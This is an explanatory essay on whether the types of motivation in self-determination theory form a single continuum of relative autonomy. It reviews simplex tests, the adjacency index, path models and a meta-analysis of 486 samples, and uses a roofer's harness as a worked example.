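# Is the relative autonomy continuum one ordered dimension?

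## The types of motivation and the claim that they form one line

Self-determination theory is a theory of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the mid-1980s. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argue that motivation differs in kind as well as amount. For example, one pupil may work at her homework out of curiosity, while another works just as hard to win a parent's approval. Ryan and Deci sort people's reasons for acting into six types and place the types on a single line, or continuum, of relative autonomy, which means how far a person feels that an action is their own choice rather than the result of pressure. Psychologists have used several statistical methods to test the idea of a single line since 1989, but they still disagree, partly because "continuum" can mean at least four different things.

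The idea that the types of motivation form a line grew out of research on rewards. In the early 1970s, Deci and others found that paying people for something they already enjoyed left them less inclined to do it afterwards. According to Deci and Ryan (2000), many psychologists saw extrinsic motivation (acting for a separate result, such as pay or a grade) as always controlling and harmful to intrinsic motivation (acting because the activity is interesting or enjoyable). But adults willingly do many things they don't enjoy. To explain this, Deci and Ryan turned to internalization, the process by which people adopt outside rules or values as their own.

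Ryan and Deci describe internalization as something people actively do, and it can stop halfway. They cite a 1994 laboratory experiment in which Deci and colleagues gave people an uninteresting task. People internalized the task more when an experimenter who respected their feelings and choices gave them a meaningful reason for it. Under controlling conditions people internalized less, and what they did internalize tended to motivate them through guilt and inner pressure. The types of extrinsic motivation, which Deci and Ryan call regulations, are meant to capture how fully internalization has succeeded.

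### Six reasons for keeping one rule

In *Assessing Employee Safety Motivation*, Fleming and Scott (2012) wrote a questionnaire for workplace safety rules, such as an employer's requirement that roofers wear a harness. They asked 492 construction workers in Ontario, "Why do you put effort into working safely?", and the workers rated a list of possible answers. The answers cover five of the six types of motivation.

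*Amotivation* is having no intention or reason to act. An amotivated roofer leaves her harness in the van, or buckles it on but never clips it to anything. She may see no value in it, doubt that she can use it properly, or doubt that it would hold. Fleming and Scott's item for amotivation is "I don't because safety is not a priority in my workplace."

With *external regulation*, the roofer clips on because other people will reward her if she does or punish her if she doesn't. The item is "In order to avoid being criticized by others." Deci and Ryan predict that behaviour of this kind fades once the rewards and threats are gone, so they would expect her to clip on less often when the foreman is away.

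In *introjected regulation*, the rewards and punishments are internal. The roofer wears her harness because she would be ashamed not to, even if nobody could see her, or because she needs to think of herself as a careful worker to feel worth anything. The item is "Because otherwise I will feel guilty." Deci and Ryan, borrowing an image from the therapist Fritz Perls, describe this as swallowing a rule whole without digesting it.

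In *identified regulation* she accepts the reason for the rule. She thinks falls are worth preventing and would use a harness on a site that didn't require one. The item for this type is "Because putting effort into working safely is important to me." Her motivation is still extrinsic, because she uses the harness as a means of not falling.

In *integrated regulation*, she has also brought that value into line with her other values and her sense of who she is. She sees working carefully as part of being a good parent and a good tradeswoman. Fleming and Scott wrote no items for this type, and many questionnaires leave it out because researchers have found it hard to distinguish from the types next to it. Howard, Gagné and Bureau (2017), in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*, quote one such item from a questionnaire for athletes: "Because it's an opportunity to just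 be who I am."

Finally, *intrinsic motivation* is doing something because it is interesting or fun. The item is "Because I enjoy working safely." Perhaps the roofer likes rigging ropes and working out where to anchor them. The example fits a little less well here, because the roofer's enjoyment would explain the behavior without the rule.

Researchers often gather the types into two groups. External and introjected regulation make up controlled motivation; identified, integrated and intrinsic make up autonomous motivation.

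### What is supposed to vary along the line

The line orders types of motivation by perceived locus of causality, which is whether a person feels that an action starts in themselves or somewhere else. This idea is older than self-determination theory. In 1958 Fritz Heider distinguished personal causation, where someone intends a result, from impersonal causation, where circumstances bring it about whatever anyone intends. Ten years later Richard deCharms divided intended action by whether people feel like the "origin" of what they do or like a "pawn" that outside forces push around.

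Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, revised the idea. They argued that "inside" means inside the person when we judge other people, but inside the self, the centre from which we feel ourselves to choose, when we judge ourselves. The roofer's guilt is in her own head, yet she can feel pressured by it much as she would by a foreman. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) similarly call an action controlled when a force compels it, whether the force lies between people or within one person's mind. Introjection can therefore count as internal to the person and still sit near the controlled end.

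Perceived locus of causality is easy to confuse with locus of control, which concerns whether people believe their actions affect results. The roofer can have an internal locus of control, because she is sure that a harness would save her life, and still wear it only because the foreman insists.

Ryan and Deci's *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000) assigns each type of motivation a perceived locus of causality. The locus is impersonal for amotivation, external for external regulation, somewhat external for introjected regulation, somewhat internal for identified regulation, and internal for both integrated regulation and intrinsic motivation. Perceived locus of causality therefore does not separate the last two types.

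Integrated regulation and intrinsic motivation differ in whether the person acts for a result. The roofer who has made safety part of who she is still wears the harness to avoid falling, and she may always find it tedious. Ryan and Deci say that extrinsic motivation does not turn into intrinsic motivation as people internalize it more. Ryan and Connell call intrinsic motivation innate rather than a product of internalization; they included it because children told them that schoolwork could be fun. The line therefore combines two distinctions. The steps from external to integrated regulation reflect how far someone has made an outside demand their own. The last step, to intrinsic motivation, is a change from acting for a result to acting for the activity's sake.

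Deci and Ryan recognize that intrinsic motivation differs from integrated regulation, and their diagram separates the two with a vertical line. They put intrinsic motivation at the far end because they regard it as the model case of self-determined action, against which the other types can be compared. This choice is reasonable, but the idea of internalization doesn't imply that intrinsic motivation must lie beyond integrated regulation, so the evidence for its place has to come from data. Amotivation raises a similar worry at the other end, since having no intention is different from having an intention under heavy pressure.

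Deci and Ryan do not present the regulations as stages that people must pass through in order. A new employee may value the harness from her first morning, without first wearing it out of fear or guilt. She may also go backwards under an overbearing supervisor, until she no longer values the harness and wears it only when someone is looking. On average, children's reasons become more internal as they grow up, but an individual child need not follow that pattern.

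### How researchers measure the types

Nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask why a person does something, list several reasons of each type, and have the person rate how true each one is. Ryan and Connell gave schoolchildren 26 reasons with four possible ratings, from "not at all true" to "very true"; Fleming and Scott used five-point ratings. The reasons of one type form a subscale, and the average of their ratings is the person's score for that type. Averaging several reasons partly cancels out the quirks of each one's wording.

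These scores record the reasons people are willing to give, which Ryan and Connell say may differ from the real causes of behaviour. A roofer who sincerely reports that safety matters to her scores high on identified regulation, even if she would stop taking precautions within a week of inspections ending.

Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, acknowledge that most intentional behaviour has several motives at once, and Ryan and Connell's averages support this. On their scale from 1 to 4, children in three groups of schools averaged 3.23 for identified reasons, 2.85 for external, 2.71 for introjected and 2.32 for intrinsic. These averages add up to about 11, whereas they would add up to 7 if every child had fully endorsed one type and completely rejected the rest.

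Researchers first study how the types relate by computing *correlations*. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across people. To calculate it, researchers express each score as its distance from the average in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), multiply each person's two distances, and average the products. Among 355 children, Ryan and Connell found a correlation of .41 between doing homework "because it's fun" and "because I want to learn", so children who endorsed one reason tended to endorse the other. The correlation between "because it's fun" and "because the teacher will yell" was −.16, so children who endorsed one of these reasons tended to endorse the other slightly less.

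A *factor* is a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer to explain why answers to a set of questionnaire items correlate. An item's *factor loading* measures how closely answers to that item follow the factor. In the simplest case, with one factor and standardized scores, each answer equals the loading times the person's level on the factor, plus a remainder specific to that item. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of .8 and .5 correlate at .40.

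An item can load on a different factor from the one it was written to measure. Fleming and Scott intended "Because I take pride in working safely" as an introjected reason, on the theory that pride is a reward people give themselves. When they analysed the answers, the item loaded significantly only on the identified factor, so they dropped it. Workers seem to have taken "pride" to mean that they cared about safety. Fleming and Scott also found that five factors, one for each type, fitted the answers better than a single factor.

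### Four claims in one word

With this vocabulary it is possible to pull apart what people may mean when they say that the regulations form a continuum.

- The *order claim*: the types have a stable order, so that types close together in it correlate more than distant ones.
- The *spacing claim*: the distances between the types are fixed, and researchers know them well enough to justify numerical weights, such as counting intrinsic motivation twice as heavily as identified regulation.
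- The *single-factor claim*: one underlying quantity accounts for people's answers about all the types.
- The *position claim*: a person's motivation for an activity has one location on the continuum, which one score can report.

Ryan and Deci assert that the types of motivation fall in order along a continuum, and in 2020 they wrote that much research had verified this. They also accept the common practice of combining the subscales into one relative autonomy score, which requires more than the types being in order.

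In an invented example, six influences, such as upbringing, a past accident and the foreman's temper, affect how workers at a firm answer the questionnaire. The influences are unrelated and equally strong, and each score is the sum of three of them.

| Type | Influences that make up the score |
|---|---|
| External | 1, 2, 3 |
| Introjected | 2, 3, 4 |
| Identified | 3, 4, 5 |
| Intrinsic | 4, 5, 6 |

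Neighbouring types share two of their three influences and correlate .67. Types two steps apart share one and correlate .33. External regulation and intrinsic motivation share none and correlate 0. These correlations fit the claimed order about as well as any data could.

Yet a single factor cannot produce these correlations. If it did, the correlation of 0 between external and intrinsic would be the product of their loadings, so at least one loading would be 0. A type with a loading of 0 would not correlate with any other type, but external and intrinsic each correlate .67 with their neighbour. The order comes entirely from overlaps between nearby types, and no influence is common to all the types.

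The spacing claim fails when we compare the first firm with a second. Suppose the second firm is identical except that its workers differ more in influence 4, which now has four times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the other influences. The types keep the same order, but external and introjected regulation now correlate only .47, while introjected regulation and intrinsic motivation, two steps apart, correlate .67. Weights that suited the first firm would not fit the second.

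As for the position claim, knowing a worker's external score at either firm doesn't help predict her intrinsic score. Many workers will score high on both, such as a roofer who loves rigging ropes and is also afraid of the foreman. She belongs at both ends of the line, but averaging her answers puts her in the middle, alongside a colleague who has no strong reason of either kind to work.

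## The simplex pattern and the first tests of the order

The order claim predicts that two types of motivation correlate less the further apart they are on the continuum. The psychometrician Louis Guttman described this pattern in 1954 in work on ability tests and called it a simplex. Ryan and Connell looked for it among types of motivation in the 1980s.

### Guttman's simplex

Suppose one arithmetic test requires only addition, a second requires addition and multiplication, and a third requires addition, multiplication and fractions. Because each test adds a skill to those required by the one before, the first has more in common with the second than with the third.

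In the simplest version, a pupil's score on each test is their score on the previous test plus an unrelated amount for the new skill. Scores then spread out more from test to test, and the correlation between any two tests is the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. If three tests have standard deviations of 9, 15 and 25, the first two correlate 9/15 = .60 and the last two correlate 15/25 = .60. The first and third correlate 9/25 = .36, which is the product of the other two correlations, .60 × .60. Variables whose correlations follow this product rule exactly form a *perfect simplex*.

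A fourth test that correlates .60 with the third gives this table:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | .60 | .36 | .22 |
| Test 2 | .60 | 1 | .60 | .36 |
| Test 3 | .36 | .60 | 1 | .60 |
| Test 4 | .22 | .36 | .60 | 1 |

The product rule implies that once we know a pupil's score on the second test, their score on the first doesn't help us predict their score on the third. The second test accounts for all of the correlation between the first and third.

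The product rule is stricter than the claim that the types fall in order. At the invented firm in the previous section, neighbouring types correlated 2/3 (.67) and types two steps apart correlated 1/3 (.33). The order was perfect, but the product rule would have required the second correlation to be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 (.44).

Scores from real questionnaires break the product rule simply because they contain error. Joreskog (1970), in *Estimation and Testing of Simplex Models ANCOVA*, therefore distinguishes the perfect simplex from the *quasi-simplex* and gives a way to test each. Suppose that a fifth of the variance in every test score is error. All the correlations in the table then shrink to four-fifths of their size, so .60 becomes .48 and .36 becomes .29. But .48 × .48 is .23, not .29, so the product rule fails for the scores even though it still holds for the abilities. Howard and colleagues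 use "quasi-simplex" a little differently, for variables that keep a predictable order but are unevenly spaced.

Guttman's arithmetic tests differ in degree, because each asks for more of the same kind of thing. Ryan and Connell took him to mean that variables in a simplex differ in both kind and degree, but Howard and colleagues say that a simplex rules out differences in kind. Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2015) say the same in *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum*, although they defend the continuum. In their account, the simplex covers degree, and Guttman needed a larger structure, the radex, to cover kind as well. This second reading is a problem for self-determination theory's use of the simplex, because the theory insists that the regulations differ in quality. Guilt, for example, is not a weaker form of enjoyment. If the regulations do differ in kind,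 there was never much reason to expect them to follow the product rule exactly.

### Ryan and Connell's schoolchildren

Ryan and Connell first gave their questionnaire about schoolwork to 718 children in three groups of schools in upstate New York. The children were in grades 3 to 6, and the questions asked why they did homework, worked in class, tried to answer questions and tried to do well. The types correlated as follows:

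| Pair of types | Steps apart | Urban (112 children) | Rural (450) | Suburban (156) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External and introjected | 1 | .34 | .54 | .35 |
| Introjected and identified | 1 | .53 | .56 | .46 |
| Identified and intrinsic | 1 | .46 | .47 | .51 |
| External and identified | 2 | .10 | .30 | −.13 |
| Introjected and intrinsic | 2 | .17 | .25 | .07 |
| External and intrinsic | 3 | .04 | .02 | −.30 |

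Four types can be arranged in twelve orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. The correlations in all three groups fit the order the theory predicts. Ryan and Connell also corrected the correlations for measurement error, in case some subscales were noisier than others, and the pattern remained.

They then asked 972 pupils in four more groups, from elementary school to high school, why they would do things like keep a promise to a friend or not hit someone when angry. This questionnaire left out intrinsic reasons because it made little sense to say that someone refrains from hitting people for enjoyment. In every group, external and identified reasons had the weakest correlation, between .08 and .24, while introjected reasons correlated between .33 and .69 with the other two types. With only three types, though, the test can only establish which one belongs in the middle.

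Ryan and Connell's choice of items weakens both results. Their first schoolwork questionnaire had 34 reasons. After a pilot study they dropped eight, some because nearly everyone gave the same answer and others because they did not fit the expected pattern. For the questions about treating others well, they kept the 20 reasons out of 25 that best matched the pattern. Testing later groups was therefore a fair way to check whether the order would turn up again in new children, but it showed little about whether the order would hold for reasons that had not been chosen to fit it.

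Ryan and Connell concluded that the reasons fall along an underlying dimension of autonomy but remain distinct. They called the pattern "simplexlike" because Guttman thought that a true simplex needed at least five variables, and they expected it only in areas of life where people internalize rules or values.

Ryan and Connell also ran a factor analysis on the rural children's answers and found two factors, one for each end of the continuum. Introjected reasons and some identified ones tended to load on both. They set this result aside because sorting the items into two groups would have discarded the middle types. That is a sensible reason to keep those types, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that one factor lies behind all the answers.

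### The adjacency index

Reading a pattern off a table leaves room for wishful thinking, so Ryan and Connell devised a numerical check. It has three steps.

1. Give each pair of types a code for closeness. Neighbours get 3, types two steps apart get 2, and external and intrinsic, the furthest pair, get 1.
2. Square each correlation. A squared correlation is the share of variance that two scores have in common, so a correlation of .50 becomes .25.
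3. Work out how well the codes predict the squared correlations across all the groups.

The 18 squared correlations for schoolwork, six from each group of schools, correlated .79 with the codes, so the codes accounted for a little over 60% of the variation among them. For the questions about treating others well, with codes of 2 and 1, the correlation was .74.

The averages behind these figures are less impressive than the figures themselves. In the schoolwork data, the squared correlations average .23 for neighbouring types, .04 for types two steps apart and .03 for the furthest pair. Nearly all of the .79 comes from the gap between neighbouring types and all other pairs, so the index provides little evidence about whether the distant pairs are in the right order.

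Squaring also removes minus signs. Among the suburban children, external and intrinsic reasons correlated at −.30. This is the best evidence for the order in the table, since the two ends of a line should have the least in common. Squared, the correlation becomes .09, which is larger than either of the squared correlations for types two steps apart, so it counts against the theory in the index.

The index can fail to detect a break in the order, as an invented example shows. Suppose neighbouring types correlate .50, types two steps apart .10, and the two ends .30. The types no longer form a straight line, because each end correlates more strongly with the other end than with the type two steps away. The index is .76, and it stays at .76 if the correlation between the ends changes to −.30, which makes the order perfect.

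Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, rejected the continuum mainly on the basis of Rasch analysis. They also tested the adjacency index on correlation tables from several samples, as Howard and colleagues recount. Some of the tables clearly fitted a simplex better than others, but the index supported the continuum every time. A high value on the index is therefore weak evidence. Ryan and Connell's correlation table is better evidence for the order than the index they built to summarise it.

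### Allowing links only between neighbours

Path analysis is a more demanding approach in which researchers draw arrows between variables and estimate the strength of each. Li and Harmer (1996), in *Testing the Simplex Assumption Underlying the Sport Motivation Scale*, drew arrows only from each type to the next, starting at amotivation and ending at intrinsic motivation. External regulation is therefore connected to identified regulation only through introjected regulation, and the model predicts that their correlation equals the product of the strengths of the two arrows between them. This is Guttman's product rule again, and researchers can compare its predictions with the observed correlations.

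Li and Harmer analysed answers from 857 college students about why they played sport. They reported that the simplex pattern held, and held equally well for men and women. But according to Howard and colleagues, the analysis also found links between non-adjacent types of motivation from opposite ends of the continuum. External regulation was linked to intrinsic motivation among men, and amotivation was linked to intrinsic motivation among women.

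Chatzisarantis, Hagger and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Perceived Locus of Causality*, ran the same kind of test on the pooled results of 21 articles about sport, exercise and physical education. They averaged the correlations across studies, corrected them for measurement error, and fitted a model with arrows only between neighbours. Its comparative fit index, which measures how much better a model fits the data than one in which nothing correlates, was .98. The maximum is 1, and researchers usually call anything above .95 good.

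But the model improved considerably when Chatzisarantis and colleagues added two arrows, one from amotivation to identified regulation (−.24) and one from external regulation to intrinsic motivation (−.20). When they split intrinsic motivation into three kinds (the pleasure of learning, of accomplishing something, and of excitement), the fit index fell to .92 and the model needed three extra arrows. They concluded that external, introjected and identified regulation form a simplex, but that amotivation and intrinsic motivation, strictly speaking, lie outside it. In their view this fits the theory, because having no motivation and enjoying an activity are different processes from internalizing a rule.

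Working out the predictions by hand makes it easier to see what went wrong at the ends. In the pooled data, the four pairs of neighbours correlate .53 (amotivation and external), .45 (external and introjected), .55 (introjected and identified) and .75 (identified and intrinsic). Multiplying these along the line gives the predictions in the third column.

| Pair of types | Steps apart | Product rule | Pooled correlation |
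|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivation and introjected | 2 | .24 | .14 |
| External and identified | 2 | .25 | .10 |
| Introjected and intrinsic | 2 | .41 | .39 |
| Amotivation and identified | 3 | .13 | −.15 |
| External and intrinsic | 3 | .19 | −.12 |
| Amotivation and intrinsic | 4 | .10 | −.27 |

In a perfect simplex, the correlation between two distant types is the product of the correlations between the neighbouring types that link them. If every pair of neighbours has a positive correlation, the correlation between distant types can approach zero but can't be negative. Sheldon and colleagues point out that early simplex models did not allow negative correlations. The theory, however, gives good reason to expect them, since someone who exercises only because a doctor nags them probably doesn't enjoy it much.

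So the ends break the product rule but keep the predicted order. Starting from amotivation, the pooled correlations are .53, .14, −.15 and −.27. From external regulation towards intrinsic motivation they are .45, .10 and −.12, and from introjected regulation .55 and .39. They fall at every step, and they also fall when we work back from intrinsic motivation. Chatzisarantis and colleagues had good grounds for saying that amotivation and intrinsic motivation do not fit a strict simplex, but in their data both types are still where the theory places them.

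The correlations differ widely between studies, though. External and identified regulation correlate .10 on average, with a standard deviation across studies of .34 even after the corrections. Correlations one standard deviation above and below that average would be .44 and −.24. Chatzisarantis and colleagues analysed education, sport and leisure exercise separately and found that the setting did not explain the differences, but they estimated that this check had a 50% chance of missing a real difference.

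The arrows also do not show that people move along the line, because reversing every arrow in a perfect simplex gives the same correlations. To find out whether a person's reasons become more internal over time, researchers would have to measure the same people's regulations more than once, which none of the studies in the meta-analysis did.

### How easily a simplex fits

More generally, path tests of this kind may not detect when data are not a simplex. In *Satisfying a Simplex Structure is Simpler than it should be*, Rogosa and Willett (1985) showed that a simplex model fitted one such dataset almost perfectly.

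Their data represented people measured on five occasions, each changing at their own constant rate. For example, if two children are equally tall this year but one was shorter last year, that child is growing faster and will be taller next year. Last year's height therefore helps to predict next year's even when we know this year's, which cannot happen in a simplex. *On Sensitivity of Structural Equation Modeling to Latent Relation Misspecifications* (Raykov, 2000) describes their example as breaking Guttman's condition as badly as possible.

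The correlations nevertheless look like a simplex. The figures that Raykov reprints give correlations of .75 between the first measurement and the second, .73 between the first and the third, .70 between the first and the fourth, and .66 between the first and the fifth. When Rogosa and Willett fitted a simplex model, the chi-square, which measures the mismatch between model and data, was 2.13. A correct model of this size would produce a chi-square of about 5 on average through chance alone. The simplex model was completely wrong, yet it fit the data well by the usual standards.

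Howard and colleagues cite this result against the path tests of the continuum, and argue that such tests will probably miss even extreme departures from a simplex. That seems a little too strong. Mandys, Dolan and Molenaar (1994), in *Two Aspects of the Simplex Model*, studied the same problem in more detail and found that steady growth does lead researchers to reject the simplex under various circumstances. Raykov simulated steady growth with two measures on each occasion, where Rogosa and Willett had one, and the simplex fit badly, with a chi-square of 571 where a correct model would average 31. His simulated people also drew apart much faster over time, so the extra measure may not explain the whole difference. But his example does show that the method can detect a wrong model when the data are informative enough.

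Chatzisarantis and colleagues had one score for each type, so their situation was closer to Rogosa and Willett's than to Raykov's. Their fit index of .98 should not count for much, since a model can reach that value by reproducing the strong correlations between neighbouring types while missing the weaker ones between types further apart. The misses deserve more attention, because if a direct link between external regulation and intrinsic motivation appears even in a lenient test, it is probably real.

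### Which claims these tests support

The early tests support the claimed order, which holds in all seven of Ryan and Connell's main groups and in the pooled correlations from sport and exercise. Ryan and Connell's selection of items cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the studies in the meta-analysis used questionnaires written by other researchers. The best support is that correlations shrink with distance along the continuum, a pattern Howard and colleagues later checked in 486 samples. The adjacency index and the fit statistics add little to this evidence.

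The same data count against the spacing claim. When Ryan and Connell asked rural junior high school pupils about treating others well, introjected reasons correlated .68 with identified reasons and .33 with external ones. Among suburban high school students, the correlations were .48 and .64. Introjected regulation stood between the other two in both groups, but it was much closer to identified regulation in the first and closer to external regulation in the second, so fixed weights could not suit both.

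A simplex is evidence against, not for, the claim that the regulations measure a single factor. If one factor lies behind four test scores, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 is then the product of all four loadings, and so is the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4. In the table of arithmetic tests, the first calculation gives .60 × .60 = .36 and the second gives .36 × .36 = .13, so no single factor can produce that table. Boomsma and Molenaar (1987), in *The Genetic Analysis of Repeated Measures. I. Simplex Models*, also show that data with a simplex structure do not fit a factor-analysis model.

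These tests don't directly address the position claim, because correlations describe how scores vary across a group of people. The types can be in the right order for the group even if someone like the roofer, who both loves rigging ropes and fears the foreman, has no single position on the line.

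## Pooled correlations from 486 samples

The correlations in a single sample can match or violate the predicted order by chance, and the studies that Chatzisarantis and colleagues pooled all concerned sport, exercise or physical education. Howard and colleagues gathered every correlation they could find between the types of motivation, including those from work and school. Their meta-analysis covers 486 samples and more than 205,000 people, so it tests the predicted order on a far larger scale than earlier work. It also shows how much the correlations vary between groups of people.

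### Collecting and averaging the correlations

Howard and colleagues looked for studies from 1989 to October 2016 that used one of 13 established questionnaires. A study qualified if it reported its results in English, had not substantially altered the questionnaire, and gave the correlation between at least two types of motivation. Hundreds of articles omitted the correlations, so they wrote to 311 authors, 57 of whom sent data for another 96 samples. The final collection held 4,111 correlations from 374 published and 88 unpublished articles, with samples ranging from 11 to 4,554 people.

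Measurement error shrinks correlations, so Howard and colleagues corrected each one before averaging. They divided it by the square root of the product of the two subscales' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not error. For example, if two subscales correlate .48 and each has a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation is .48/.80 = .60. When a study reported no reliability, they used the questionnaire's average reliability.

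They then averaged the correlations with a random-effects model. This model allows the true correlation between, for instance, external and identified regulation to differ between populations, and estimates both its average and its spread. A simpler model would assume that the true correlation is the same everywhere and that samples differ only by chance.

### Checking the order row by row

These are the averages:

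| | Amotivation | External | Introjected | Identified | Integrated | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | — | .510 | .113 | −.389 | −.248 | −.477 |
| External | .510 | — | .600 | .173 | .128 | −.093 |
| Introjected | .113 | .600 | — | .603 | .516 | .313 |
| Identified | −.389 | .173 | .603 | — | .913 | .854 |
| Integrated | −.248 | .128 | .516 | .913 | — | .818 |
| Intrinsic | −.477 | −.093 | .313 | .854 | .818 | — |

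Howard and colleagues print the correlation matrix twice, and three cells differ. In the second version, the correlation between external and introjected regulation is .564, from 449 samples instead of 457, and the correlation between amotivation and identified regulation is −.370, from 300 samples instead of 302. The correlation between identified regulation and intrinsic motivation is .853, a trivial difference from the first version. None of these differences changes the order.

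If the order claim is right, the correlations in each row should fall as we move away from the dash in either direction. With integrated regulation left out, they do so in every row. Introjected regulation, for example, correlates .600 with external regulation and .113 with amotivation on one side, and .603 with identified regulation and .313 with intrinsic motivation on the other. Of the 60 possible orders of the five types, only this one gives this result. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because Howard and colleagues give each average a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for sampling error, and among these five types no two intervals in the same row and on the same side of the dash overlap.

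Publication bias is also less of a concern here than in most meta-analyses, because journals have little reason to prefer studies that find a particular strength of correlation between guilt and personal values. The five types fall in the same order in the unpublished data.

Integrated regulation breaks the predicted order twice. It should be the closest type to intrinsic motivation, but its correlation with intrinsic motivation is .818 (confidence interval .756 to .865), lower than identified regulation's .854 (.826 to .878). These intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. Amotivation should also correlate more negatively with integrated than with identified regulation, but the average correlations are −.248 with integrated and −.389 with identified. This break is less likely to be chance because the confidence intervals are well apart.

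Both breaks come from comparing a small set of samples with a much larger one. Only 76 samples measured both amotivation and integrated regulation, while 302 measured both amotivation and identified regulation. About half of the 76 came from sport, where amotivation has an unusually weak correlation with identified regulation, so the two averages partly reflect different activities. Within sport the order is correct, with amotivation correlating −.14 with identified regulation and −.20 with integrated regulation. In exercise the break remains (−.52 with identified and −.31 with integrated), but the sample sizes are again uneven, with 100 samples for the first figure and only 26 for the second.

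A fairer comparison comes from the Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire, which measures all six types. Each of its average correlations draws on 22 to 25 samples, so most of the same people probably contributed to all of them. Intrinsic motivation correlates .84 with integrated regulation and .71 with identified regulation, while amotivation correlates −.19 and −.14 with them, both as the theory predicts. In the one small exception, introjected regulation correlates more strongly with integrated regulation (.26) than with identified regulation (.23), when the theory predicts the reverse.

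Individual samples can be less orderly than the pooled data. *Behavioral regulation in sport questionnaire and sport motivation scale-II*, a 2025 comparison, found two correlations out of the expected order on the first questionnaire, both involving introjected regulation, and more on the second. Integrated and identified regulation correlate so highly (.913 in the pooled data) that small differences in the sample or the wording can reverse their order.

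### The product rule on the pooled data

The pooled matrix can also be used to check Guttman's product rule. The table below leaves out integrated regulation, because few samples included a measure of it, and treats identified regulation and intrinsic motivation as adjacent.

| Pair of types | Steps apart | Product rule | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivation and introjected | 2 | .31 | .11 |
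| External and identified | 2 | .36 | .17 |
| Introjected and intrinsic | 2 | .51 | .31 |
| Amotivation and identified | 3 | .18 | −.39 |
| External and intrinsic | 3 | .31 | −.09 |
| Amotivation and intrinsic | 4 | .16 | −.48 |

For external regulation and intrinsic motivation, the prediction is .600 × .603 × .854 = .31, but the pooled correlation is −.093. All six predictions are too high, and each is further off than it was in the data of Chatzisarantis and colleagues. Measurement error can't explain this, because it weakens correlations without turning positive ones negative, and Howard and colleagues had already corrected for it. The types therefore keep their order but don't form a perfect simplex.

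In a perfect simplex, external regulation and intrinsic motivation would be unrelated among people with equal introjected and equal identified scores. In the pooled matrix, they still correlate at about −.24 when those scores are held equal. Pressure and enjoyment therefore seem to be directly opposed, beyond what their distance on the continuum would explain.

The signs in the matrix also rule out the simplest version of the single-factor claim. Introjected regulation correlates positively with both external regulation and intrinsic motivation. If one factor explained all three correlations, all three types would load on it with the same sign, so external regulation and intrinsic motivation would also correlate positively. Their correlation is slightly negative, with a confidence interval from −.131 to −.055.

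These calculations treat the matrix as if it described one group of people, but each cell comes from a different set of samples, so the combined results can be impossible. Across the samples that used the Academic Motivation Scale, a questionnaire about why students study, identified regulation correlates .94 with external regulation and .76 with intrinsic motivation. When one score correlates *a* with a second score and *b* with a third, the second and third must correlate at least *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). External regulation and intrinsic motivation must therefore correlate at least .49, but Howard and colleagues report an average of .34. No group of students could produce all three correlations, which come from nine, six and four samples respectively.

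However, mismatched samples do not explain why the product rule fails. In physical education, all the correlations among the four types from external to intrinsic come from the same 27 samples, which used Ryan and Connell's questionnaire. The correlations between neighbouring types are .51, .51 and .97, so the rule predicts .25 between external regulation and intrinsic motivation, but the average is −.35.

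### How much the samples disagree

Howard and colleagues measure disagreement between samples with I², the percentage of the variation in a correlation that reflects real differences between samples rather than chance. Values above 75% conventionally count as considerable. Across the 15 pairs of types, I² ranges from 94% to 99.8%.

I² can mislead on its own because it measures the share of variation that comes from real differences, not how large those differences are. When samples are large, chance produces little variation, so even small real differences can make up nearly all of the total. The estimated standard deviation of the true correlations is more informative, and here it is large. For external and identified regulation, the average correlation is .173, but one standard deviation either side of it runs from −.52 to .73. (Howard and colleagues report these standard deviations on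 Fisher's z scale, which stretches out correlations near 1 and −1; the ranges here are converted back to correlations.) If the correlations follow a bell curve on that scale, about a third of populations lie outside this range. The same range is .11 to .86 for external and introjected regulation, and −.44 to .28 for external regulation and intrinsic motivation.

The confidence interval for external and identified regulation is much narrower, from .106 to .239. It measures how precisely 460 samples estimate the average correlation, but does little to predict the correlation in a new sample. A researcher who gives a questionnaire to 400 nurses should not expect a correlation near .17.

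To try to explain the disagreement, Howard and colleagues split the samples by area of life, questionnaire, country, employment status and level of schooling, and tested whether correlations changed with people's average age or the proportion of men. None of these factors explained much of it. I² was still between about 95% and 99.9% within single areas of life for nearly all the pairs with more than a few samples, and it stayed above 92% within single countries.

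### Different activities and questionnaires

That does not mean the correlations are the same in every area of life. Samples disagree within each area, but the averages for the areas also differ:

| Pair of types | Work | Sport | Exercise | Physical education | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External and introjected | .52 | .71 | .43 | .53 | .63 |
| Introjected and identified | .64 | .59 | .57 | .55 | .78 |
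| Identified and intrinsic | .82 | .85 | .84 | .96 | .78 |
| External and identified | .16 | .46 | −.07 | −.12 | .62 |
| Introjected and intrinsic | .35 | .37 | .24 | .34 | .41 |
| External and intrinsic | .02 | .06 | −.20 | −.33 | .01 |

The four types of motivation, from external regulation to intrinsic motivation, keep their order in all five areas. The order barely holds in education, where external regulation correlates .63 with introjected regulation and .62 with identified regulation. Students who study because of rewards or pressure also tend to say that studying matters to them. In exercise and physical education, these two kinds of reasons are almost unrelated.

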